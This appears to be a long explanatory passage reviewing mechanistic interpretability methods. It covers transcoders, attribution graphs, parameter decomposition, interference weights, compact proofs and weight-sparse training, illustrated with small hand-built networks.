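A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists through several layers needs only one latent. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used such latents to draw attribution graphs. The nodes are the latents active on one prompt, and the edges are their contributions to each other and to the answer. When the transcoders replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model outright, the most likely next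 token stayed the same about half the time.

To make a graph match the original model on a given prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt and add an error node at every token and layer, containing whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected replacement then reproduces the model's output exactly. The error nodes would produce this match for any transcoder, however poor, so it is not evidence that the latents are right.

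### The right outputs from different neurons

A transcoder trained to map the 50-neuron network's 100 inputs to its 100 outputs would probably learn 100 latents, each of which computes the ReLU of one input and writes mainly to the matching output. These latents would describe well which functions the network computes but would misrepresent how it computes them, because each latent computes its function separately, while the network shares its 50 neurons among the 100 functions.

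The difference matters when two active inputs share a neuron. With inputs of 1 and −1, the shared neuron stays off, and the first output falls from about 0.81 to about 0.65. The transcoder would still give 0.81, because its second latent is off and cannot affect the first. In an attribution graph, an error node of about −0.16 would fill the gap, so the graph would match the network exactly without showing that the second input had any effect. Such cases would be fairly common, since the codeword lengths imply that roughly half of all pairs of inputs share a neuron.

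A transcoder could avoid the error by copying the original 50 neurons. But one positive input would then activate five to seven latents instead of one, and the sparsity term in the loss penalizes that. So training favors an approximation that separates the functions over an exact copy of the mechanism.

With enough latents, a transcoder could also learn a separate latent for each pair of inputs that interfere. That would take thousands of latents, none of which would correspond to a distinct part of the network. Something similar may happen in language models. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis of addition in which each sum had its own latent, like an entry in a lookup table. The researchers who did that analysis proposed replacing the latents with a few low-rank linear maps, each active on some inputs, but called the method preliminary.

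### Connections that come only from overlap

Knowing the right features would still not give a clean diagram of their connections. The virtual weight between an earlier and a later feature measures how they are connected. Researchers can compute it by multiplying the earlier feature's direction by the weight matrix and taking the dot product of the result with the later feature's read-off vector.

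Suppose a layer connects "wheels" to "car" with strength 1, and no other connection to "car" is useful. If the direction for "poetry" overlaps the one for "wheels" by 0.1, the virtual weight from "poetry" to "car" is also 0.1. This is an interference weight. "Poetry" does raise the reading for "car" slightly, but only because its direction overlaps the one for "wheels".

A single interference weight is harmless, but a layer can have many of them. In 768 dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.036. If the layer holds 10,000 other features, about 56 of them will overlap with "wheels" by more than 0.1, positively or negatively. A list of every connection to "car" stronger than 0.1 would contain one useful connection and about 56 interference weights.

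*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah et al., 2025) reproduced this mixture of useful and interference weights in small networks. According to Shi and colleagues, the weight distribution resembled one from a one-layer language model. For one feature in that language model, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues labeled their report low-confidence.

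In the 50-neuron network, a threshold on connection strength would probably separate the intended connections from the interference. Each of the 100 intended connections from an input to its own output has a strength of about 0.81, while the other 9,900 would each have a strength of about 0.08 if the interference is evenly spread. But the 99 unintended connections from one input have about as much squared strength in total as the intended one, so deleting them would produce a diagram of a network noticeably more accurate than the real one.

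### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each the size of the whole network. Training has three aims:

1. The components must add up to the original weights.
2. Few components should be necessary on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and penalizes any change in the output.
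3. Each active component should be simple, which here means that its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction.

The method gives a set of components and an estimate of which ones the network uses on each input. In the pentagon network, it found five components, one per feature. They pointed almost exactly along the feature directions, with a cosine of 0.998, but were about 11% too short.

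The paper also tested the method on the 100-function network trained on squared error. The method started with 130 components, because some stop being used during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. The researchers then switched off a random half of the components. The output for an active input barely changed if its own component stayed on, but changed a lot if that component was off. A few components also partly handled a second function.

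Bhagat and colleagues later showed that this network's low loss depended on mixing between its inputs and outputs, so the network was probably not computing in superposition. The method still found 100 components because it only requires different inputs to use different parts of the weights. The number of components therefore does not show how many functions a network computes well.

The natural decomposition of the network trained on fourth-power loss also has 100 components. Each would contain the weights from one input to its codeword and the weights from the neurons to the matching output. These components add up to the full weights, and comparing them would show which neurons they share. A transcoder with one latent per function would not show that sharing. The components should be easy to find when each input has its own dimension, so a version of the network with overlapping inputs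 would be a better test.

Even this decomposition would miss some of what the network does. If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, that input's component alone produces the output of 0.81. The unwanted outputs of about 0.08 require the output weights of the other 99 components. Switching those components off would remove this interference, and the method would measure this as a departure from the original network.

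### Testing what can be switched off

In attribution-based decomposition, every component takes as much memory as the original network, and the user must choose in advance how many components may be active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces these large components with rank-one subcomponents, each inside a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

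A second, trained network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. A penalty pushes g towards 0, so a subcomponent counts as important only if removing it changes the output.

The random multipliers catch errors that an on-off test would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so both might appear unimportant. If each is instead multiplied by its own random number between 0 and 1, they no longer cancel, and the output is typically off by about 0.4. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks used to test its predecessor, including the 100-function network trained on squared error. It also worked on two harder toy networks where its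 predecessor had struggled.

Random strengths are a weaker test when there are many subcomponents. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With random strengths, the total shift is typically about 0.03. Someone trying to cause an error could shift the output by 0.5 by keeping the subcomponents that push it up and removing the rest.

The latest version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful combinations during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used VPD to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model, a first for these methods. The decomposition left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, which hold more than half of that model's weights.

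VPD also addresses a problem that arises when computations share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which 64 small circuits share layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits start or end on the same neurons, so the weights for all eight add up to a single rank-one matrix. Penalizing the number of active subcomponents doesn't favor splitting that matrix, because one subcomponent is active whether or not it is split.

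VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. If each of the eight circuits is active on N inputs, the penalty is about 8N log₂ N when each has its own subcomponent and 8N log₂(8N) when they are merged into one, so merging adds 3 to the penalty for each use. The paper still found signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

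Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, of which about 205 were important at any one token. The table gives the model's prediction loss under different settings. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

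| Active subcomponents | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The important subcomponents alone preserve much of the model's behavior, but the others matter in combination, since removing them all raises the loss by more than 0.2. The adversarial test, which searches for a harmful combination, gave worse results. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the predictions were useless.

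Bushnaq and colleagues think that robustness can be improved but do not want it to be complete. An adversary can add up small amounts of interference from otherwise inactive circuits, and a fully robust description would have to include all of them. The 50-neuron network has this problem on a small scale, because its 99 unneeded components each affect the output by about 0.08. A short description of a network that computes in superposition therefore has to leave out some circuits that can change the output in combination.

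When each method replaced all four of this model's MLP layers, VPD gave a lower loss than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with their usual training, for the same number of active pieces. This advantage disappeared when the methods were trained on matching objectives, although VPD's performance depended less than the transcoders' on being tested the same way it was trained.

VPD and transcoders differed most clearly in the number of pieces they used. When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. VPD discourages narrow duplicates because a duplicate that is supposed to be unimportant can still activate and distort the output. VPD is better suited to estimating how many operations a network contains, since a count that grows with the size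 of the tool gives little information about the network.

The subcomponent counts don't show more operations than neurons. Each of the model's MLP layers has 3,072 neurons. The first layer has the most subcomponents in use, 3,709, but they are spread over four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. The second layer has 848 in use. This is only weak evidence against computation in superposition, because the model is small and subcomponents can combine at the neurons to produce many more functions than there are subcomponents.

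VPD also applies to attention, which attribution graphs based on transcoders usually hold fixed. Language models often have attention heads that focus on the previous token, and researchers tend to study these heads one at a time. In this model, one subcomponent supported that behavior in several heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect.

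In another test, the researchers edited a subcomponent involved in predicting emoticons so that the model would complete them with the letter "o". The edit worked, although they had chosen an easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

### The missing nonlinearity

Bushnaq and colleagues say that their decomposition does not yet explain the model's computation. They draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt. The graphs do not show what function connects the subcomponents, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

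In the 50-neuron network, the missing function is simple. If two components with values a and b share a neuron, that neuron computes ReLU(0.34a + 0.34b), plus small contributions from other inputs. The components give the two weights, but how a and b interact depends on the ReLU. A list of the components and the rule for each shared neuron would fully describe the network. For a language model, such a list could be unmanageably long if hundreds of subcomponents typically shared each neuron. A preliminary analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they describe this as far from conclusive.

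Decomposing the weights also relies on the assumption that a network's mechanisms combine by addition, which Olah and colleagues question in their report on interference weights. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can separate useful connections from interference in a network where both are known.

### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) provides the newest comparison. Its method, ASPD, learns a dictionary of activation directions and one rank-one weight component for each direction. Each component is on only when its direction is active. ASPD trains the components to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, whereas VPD evaluates its subcomponents by the model's final output.

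Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four text examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, adapted to one matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
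| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD with ASPD's local training signal | 43% | 25% | 24% |

VPD did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better than chance on Qwen. Another test on Qwen measured how selectively a chosen feature changed when the components most closely linked to it were removed. Removing ASPD's components was 6.7 times as selective as removing random components, and removing the transcoder's was 2.5 times as selective. Removing VPD's was no more selective than removing random ones.

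These results cast doubt on whether VPD in its present form works beyond small models. On the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's subcomponents about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, once they ignored very small importance values. Cao and colleagues tried similar cutoffs on the larger models, but VPD still scored close to chance. However, they tested only one matrix per model and ran VPD themselves as a competitor to their own method, so better tuning might have improved its results.

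ASPD also drops two attractive requirements of parameter decomposition, that the components add up to the original weights and that the model keep working when unused components are active. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to the adapted transcoder, its results generally got worse. The tests measure whether a component has a recognizable meaning and a selective effect. The components of a good substitute for the matrix could pass these tests even if they didn't divide up the original weights correctly.

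A single matrix also contains no nonlinearity. In the 50-neuron network, ASPD would probably find 100 components in the input matrix, each writing one codeword, and 100 in the output matrix, each reading one. Neither set would describe the ReLUs, which lie between the two matrices.

Cao and colleagues connect components across matrices by scoring pairs on how strongly they are active together and how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. In GPT-2 small, this linked a component for names such as NBC and Fox to a component for news in general on the other side of the same layer's neurons. The score ranks likely connections but does not identify the function the neurons compute.

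### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read instead of untangling a finished one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups such methods under "interpretability by design". One is weight-sparse training, which uses the ordinary prediction loss but forces most weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which researchers can follow directly.

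Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) compared sparse models, in which most weights are zero, with ordinary models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could still perform simple tasks. In the sparse models, this part was about one-sixteenth the size of that in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. But a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of equal ability. Larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and readability, although the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

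The 50-neuron network suggests why forcing too many weights to zero could limit what a network can compute. About 550 of its 5,000 input weights are large, and the rest are close to zero. Setting the small weights to zero and retraining might preserve the codewords and make them easy to see. But if only 100 input weights could be nonzero, each input could connect to only one neuron. The output layer couldn't distinguish two inputs connected to the same neuron, so the network could compute only 50 of the functions properly.

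A network with 100 neurons could compute all 100 functions with 100 input weights. Sparse weights therefore favor wide layers with separate neurons over narrow layers with shared ones. The network becomes easier to read, partly because this removes the computation in superposition that researchers want to understand in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues report early signs that sparse models can also help explain existing dense ones.

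## When is a mechanistic explanation satisfying?

We can use an explanation to predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs only if the explanation covers both which features the network stores and how it computes with them. The two hand-built name networks are small enough to test this claim. Both receive each name on its own input and correctly classify all 64 pairs of a first name and a surname. The additive network has six neurons that detect matching names and a threshold on their total. The subtractive network has two neurons that stay off only when the two names' numbers cancel.

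### Where the name networks disagree

If the input contains no names, each neuron in the additive network receives only its bias of −1 and outputs 0. The output layer subtracts 2.5, so the network classifies the input as "not famous". In the subtractive network, the sum t is 0, as it is for a real athlete, so both neurons stay off and the network classifies the input as "famous".

| Input | Additive network | Subtractive network |
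|---|---|---|
| Any of the 64 pairs | correct | correct |
| No names | −2.5, not famous | t = 0, famous |
| "Babe" and "Ruth", each at half strength | −2.5, not famous | t = 0, famous |
| "Babe", "Peyton" and "Ruth" | 2.5, famous | t = 2, not famous |

A description of the stored inputs cannot predict these differences, because it is the same for both networks. A table of the 64 correct answers cannot predict them either.

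The six neurons identify the athlete and the two neurons don't, so one could object that a list of the features in every layer would tell the networks apart. A small change to the additive network meets this objection. If we subtract 1 from all the weights between names and neurons and raise every neuron's bias from −1 to +1, the changes cancel, because each valid pair contains exactly two names. Every neuron then has the same output as before on all 64 pairs.

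The altered neurons start on, and each turns off if the input includes a name from outside its group. With no names, all six output 1, the score is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the verdict is "famous". "Babe" alone leaves three neurons on and scores 0.5, so the verdict is again "famous". The original network rejects both inputs.

The original and altered networks have different weights, but their inputs, neuron activations and outputs are identical on the valid pairs. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained on those pairs would therefore get the same data from both networks. Someone who knows that the original neurons detect two matching names, while the altered ones detect a mismatch, can predict both networks' outputs on the empty input.

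An empty input is a fair test even though nobody designed either network for one, because language models often receive inputs that their builders didn't plan for. Researchers also create unusual inputs when they set a feature to zero to see whether it matters. Setting "Ruth" to zero in "Babe Ruth" changes the original network's verdict but not the altered network's.

### What should an explanation have to do?

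Published explanations of real networks can conflict too. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations seemed valid. The paper draws on the philosophy of science for ways to choose between such explanations. It separates accuracy, the probability an explanation assigns to the data used to build it, from fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to new data. "The neurons look for matches" and "the neurons look for mismatches" are equally accurate on the 64 pairs, so choosing between them requires other inputs.

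An explanation should also survive intervention. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a program with one step for each part of the network, and set four conditions:

1. Running the program up to any step gives the same features that one can read from the network at that point.
2. Each single step, starting from the network's own features, gives the correct next features.
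3. Replacing all of the network up to some point with the program leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing a single part of the network with its step also leaves the answer unchanged.

Each condition may fail on a small fraction of inputs. Testing the steps one at a time is not enough, because their errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network for modular addition tested only individual steps.

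Whether an explanation meets the four conditions depends on the chosen set of inputs. The program "a neuron fires when both names belong to its group" meets all four on the 64 pairs, for both the original additive network and the altered one. Meeting the conditions is therefore little evidence that an explanation holds for inputs outside the set.

A complete copy of the weights would meet every standard so far without explaining anything, so an explanation must also be short. To judge whether it is short, we have to decide what to compare its length with.

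### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy over all its inputs. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most arithmetic, while a bound of 0% takes none and is useless. By this measure, a good explanation gives a high bound with little arithmetic.

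In one study, 151 small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer were trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
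| The network splits into three paths, and word order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Attention also depends almost only on the size of each number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It saves so much arithmetic because it checks simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, instead of running the network on all 16.8 million four-number inputs. If the network is right on every such sequence made from an input's own numbers, it is also right on that input.

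Shorter proofs generally left fewer of the network's free parameters unexplained. Among proofs of similar length that assumed a simple attention pattern, the bounds were higher for networks whose attention was closer to that pattern. The height of the bound can therefore help measure how faithful an explanation is, which can't be judged from the length of the proof alone.

The length of a proof differs from the length of a description of the network. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Filan, Gross said that a proof compresses the record of running the network on every input. A substitute with more parameters than the original network can still shorten that record if few of its parts are active at a time, so by this standard the large size of transcoders does not disqualify them as explanations.

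### Why small errors defeat short proofs

The shortest proofs fail because of noise. In the networks that find the largest number, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all the differences in attention and is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the attention comes from multiplying several matrices together, and including that multiplication would make the proofs too long. The shortest proofs instead simplify each matrix separately and assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful.

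Networks that use superposition have many small errors of this kind. In the earlier example of a million features in 1,100 dimensions, ten active features typically shift the reading of an absent feature by only about 0.1. A proof that covers every input must also allow for the case where the ten active features are those that overlap most with the absent one. Each of those overlaps is about 0.13, so together they give a false reading of about 1.3. Such inputs exist, but they are extremely rare.

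A layer with 11,000 dimensions would probably have no such inputs, but proving this directly means comparing all 500 billion pairs of directions. Gross told Filan that doing much better for random directions would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, and that the alternative is to choose the directions by a rule that limits their overlaps. Gross was also advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise, which works for activity that serves no purpose but not for interference from circuits that the network needs for something else.

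The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using a heuristic explanation instead, which assumes that errors have no structure unless someone has pointed some out. Similarly, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros by treating the digits as random. ARC's heuristic explanation of the largest-number network gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

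The estimate can be wrong if the errors have an unnoticed pattern. ARC hopes that a thorough search for structure will make this unlikely. Accepting the remaining risk seems reasonable when estimating average performance, but less so when someone is deliberately looking for the ten worst features to switch on.

### Opening a black box in modular addition

MLP layers are harder to explain than the attention-only networks because of their nonlinearity. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained one that earlier researchers had treated as a black box. Their network adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 59. Others had already worked out most of its method:

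1. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. It uses several circles, on which the angle grows at different rates.
2. It averages the two positions. The average points along a line at half the sum of the two angles.
3. The MLP layer doubles this angle, which gives the sum itself.
4. The output layer chooses the number whose angle matches.

Researchers had confirmed the third step by running all 3,481 inputs through the layer, but they did not know how the neurons did it.

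Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a preferred angle φ. If the average points at angle θ, the neuron's output is proportional to ReLU(cos(θ − φ)), so it responds most strongly when the two angles match. Its output weights point at twice its preferred angle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral over the whole circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ).

The same formula holds with sines in place of cos(2φ) and cos(2θ), so the total points at 2θ.

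Even eight neurons, with preferred angles 45 degrees apart, can approximately double an angle θ. Let θ be 30 degrees. The neurons at 0, 45, 90 and −45 degrees output 0.87, 0.97, 0.5 and 0.26, and the other four output 0. The output weights of the four active neurons point at 0, 90, 180 and −90 degrees. The weighted sum is (0.87 − 0.5, 0.97 − 0.26) = (0.37, 0.71), which points at about 63 degrees instead of 60.

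The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely has 512 neurons in four main groups, one for each circle. The sum over neurons differs from the integral by 3% to 5%. The proof does not run the layer on every input, and its upper bounds on this error are 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% is informative, but these are loose because the preferred angles are unevenly spaced. Crowded stretches of the circle partly make up for the gaps beside them, and nobody has found a way to include this in the proof that takes little computation.

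The analysis also explained why the network's outputs hardly weaken when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on a circle, even though their average is then close to zero, which should make the answer weak. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also respond slightly to a second circle, on which angles grow twice as fast, and that this response supports the right answer in exactly those cases. They would have missed this if they had treated the layer as a black box.

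The explanation fit some networks better than others. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had matching circles on the input and output sides of all their neurons. In 78 of those, the output angles closely followed twice the input angles on every main circle.

This MLP layer uses many neurons to double each angle, so it is not an example of computation in superposition. But it shows that a step spread over many neurons can have a short explanation even when no single neuron reveals it. The explanation depends on a symmetry, because turning the circle leaves the problem unchanged. A list of athletes has no comparable symmetry. When Filan raised this concern, Gross suggested that language has looser regularities of the same kind, such as synonyms that a model treats alike. It is still unknown whether these regularities are enough to explain an MLP layer in a language model.

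### Is the real network an imitation of a larger one?

Many researchers think of a network with shared neurons as a compressed imitation of a larger one, in which each function has its own neuron and most possible connections are absent. An explanation could then describe the larger network and treat everything else as interference. For the 50-neuron network trained on fourth-power loss, the larger network has 100 neurons, each computing one ReLU. This description is short, and it accurately describes the task that training rewarded.

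Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that work on AI alignment can ignore interference weights, which worsen a model's predictions or at least don't improve them. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the answer may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole network this way. They also mention a hypothesis that interference causes adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately adjusted to make a network fail.

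The 50-neuron network suggests how this could happen, because each active input changes each of the other outputs by about 0.08. Someone who switched on ten inputs that all raise the output for the same absent feature could bring that output to roughly 0.8, about the same as for a feature that is present. The 100-neuron network would still output 0 for that feature. A description of the 100-neuron network is therefore good enough to explain the 50-neuron network on typical sparse inputs, but someone worried about deliberate attacks would also have to explain the interference.

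Interference may also be less random than "noise" implies. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, 2026) found interference patterns shared by two small models and used them to predictably change the behavior of larger models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for explanations that limit how much omitted details can matter, but it is a research agenda and doesn't yet show that this is possible.

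In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson expanded a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into a network with about 331 million weights. They used a transcoder for the MLP layer and wrote out the connections among tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs.

Some of these weights were clearly interference, and their size was a poor guide to their role. When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest direct connection from "IN" favors the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections outweigh this one, and the model predicts the final "E" because all of its paths give "E" a fairly high score.

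Turner and colleagues then removed the weights with the least effect on the output.

| Weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3 million | large |

Most of the weights were dispensable, as the larger-network idea predicts, but the remaining network was far from sparse. Removing 85% of the weights still left about 17 times as many as the original model had parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped the model's predictions on average, though mostly by tiny amounts. About 2.4% of the sampled weights accounted for 90% of the total help, or about eight million weights if the whole model follows the same pattern. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of features would give a sparser network.

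The choice of features is also a problem, because more than one larger network may fit the same activations. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing activations tends to find features of the activations, which may not be the features the model computes with. Suppose a layer stores the size, color and sweetness of a fruit, and later layers use only those three properties. A dictionary trained on the layer might contain features for "lemon", "cherry" and "melon", because these are common combinations. A larger network with a neuron for each fruit would reproduce the activations, but through operations that the model never performs.

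Knowing the right larger network would not fully explain the smaller one's weights either. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension and must both be doubled. The larger network has two weights of 2, but the smaller one needs only one weight of 2 for both features, so adding up the larger network's weights does not give the smaller network's.

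### When is a lookup table enough?

After trying to explain how Pythia looks up athletes' sports, Google DeepMind's team suggested that the early MLP layers may have little structure beyond a lookup table. Researchers already treat a model's token embeddings as a table, without explaining why each token has its particular vector. The team proposed treating the early layers the same way, as a table that turns a full name into a vector, and studying how later layers use that vector. It expected most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the later layers.

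ARC's way of scoring explanations gives this position some support. It adds the bits of surprise in an explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. A lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. For the name networks, specifying which eight of the 64 pairs are famous takes about 32 bits. Noting that every name belongs to exactly one athlete reduces this to about 15 bits. The pairings are arbitrary, so no account of the neurons could make the list much shorter.

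Lawrence Chan, a co-author of both papers on proofs, agreed that factual recall may have no good mechanistic explanation. If a model hashes each name and then looks up the result, the hashed vectors might contain no interpretable features. Language models can also repeat random strings from their training data, which have no internal logic to discover. Chan still hoped that researchers could recognize the circuits that use the facts, and that understanding those circuits would be enough to detect dangerous capabilities.

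However, a failed search is weak evidence that a layer has no structure. The MLP layer for modular addition also looked like a black box, and a table of 3,481 entries could have replaced it. Yip and colleagues argue that leaving such a layer unexplained leaves many free parameters in the explanation of the network, which makes it harder to detect anomalies or give strong guarantees. There was more reason to expect structure in that layer, though, because addition follows a rule, unlike the choice of famous athletes.

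A table also gives no information about names that aren't in it. The additive network gives "Peyton Ruth" a score of −0.5 and "Peyton Jordan" a score of −1.5, so a small disturbance is more likely to make it accept "Peyton Ruth". In the subtractive network, the numbers for the first and last names miss cancelling by 1 for both people, so the network is equally close to accepting either. To predict which invented people a model might treat as real, we would need to know how it does the lookup.

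### Monitoring, editing and guarantees

Knowing what a network stores is enough for some kinds of monitoring. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a language model further on a narrow subject biases its activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. An auditor can use this bias without knowing how the layers produce it, as long as it remains readable in the models they want to check.

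A monitor is less reliable when a network gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. In the subtractive network, the empty input leaves both neurons off, as "Babe Ruth" does. A monitor that reads only those neurons can't tell the two inputs apart. Someone who understands how the neurons work would know to check separately that two names are present.

Editing a network requires more knowledge of its computation if the edit could have side effects that nobody tests for. Disabling one neuron in the additive network makes it reject the four athletes whose codewords include that neuron, but it still rejects every wrong pair. After the same edit, the subtractive network still accepts all eight athletes but also accepts 28 of the 56 wrong pairs. Trying all 64 possible pairs reveals this, but nobody can try every input to a language model. Storage-level knowledge is therefore enough for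 an edit only when the tests cover the likely side effects.

Guaranteeing a network's behavior on every input is the most demanding use of a mechanistic explanation. Without an account of the computation, a proof would require running the network on each input, which is impossible for a language model. When neurons are shared, the proof must also bound the interference, because rare inputs can make many small errors add up. An estimate of typical performance can treat those errors as random, and it may be all that someone choosing between two models needs. But it would not rule out failures on individual inputs, such as the empty input, which makes the subtractive network recognize an athlete when none is present.
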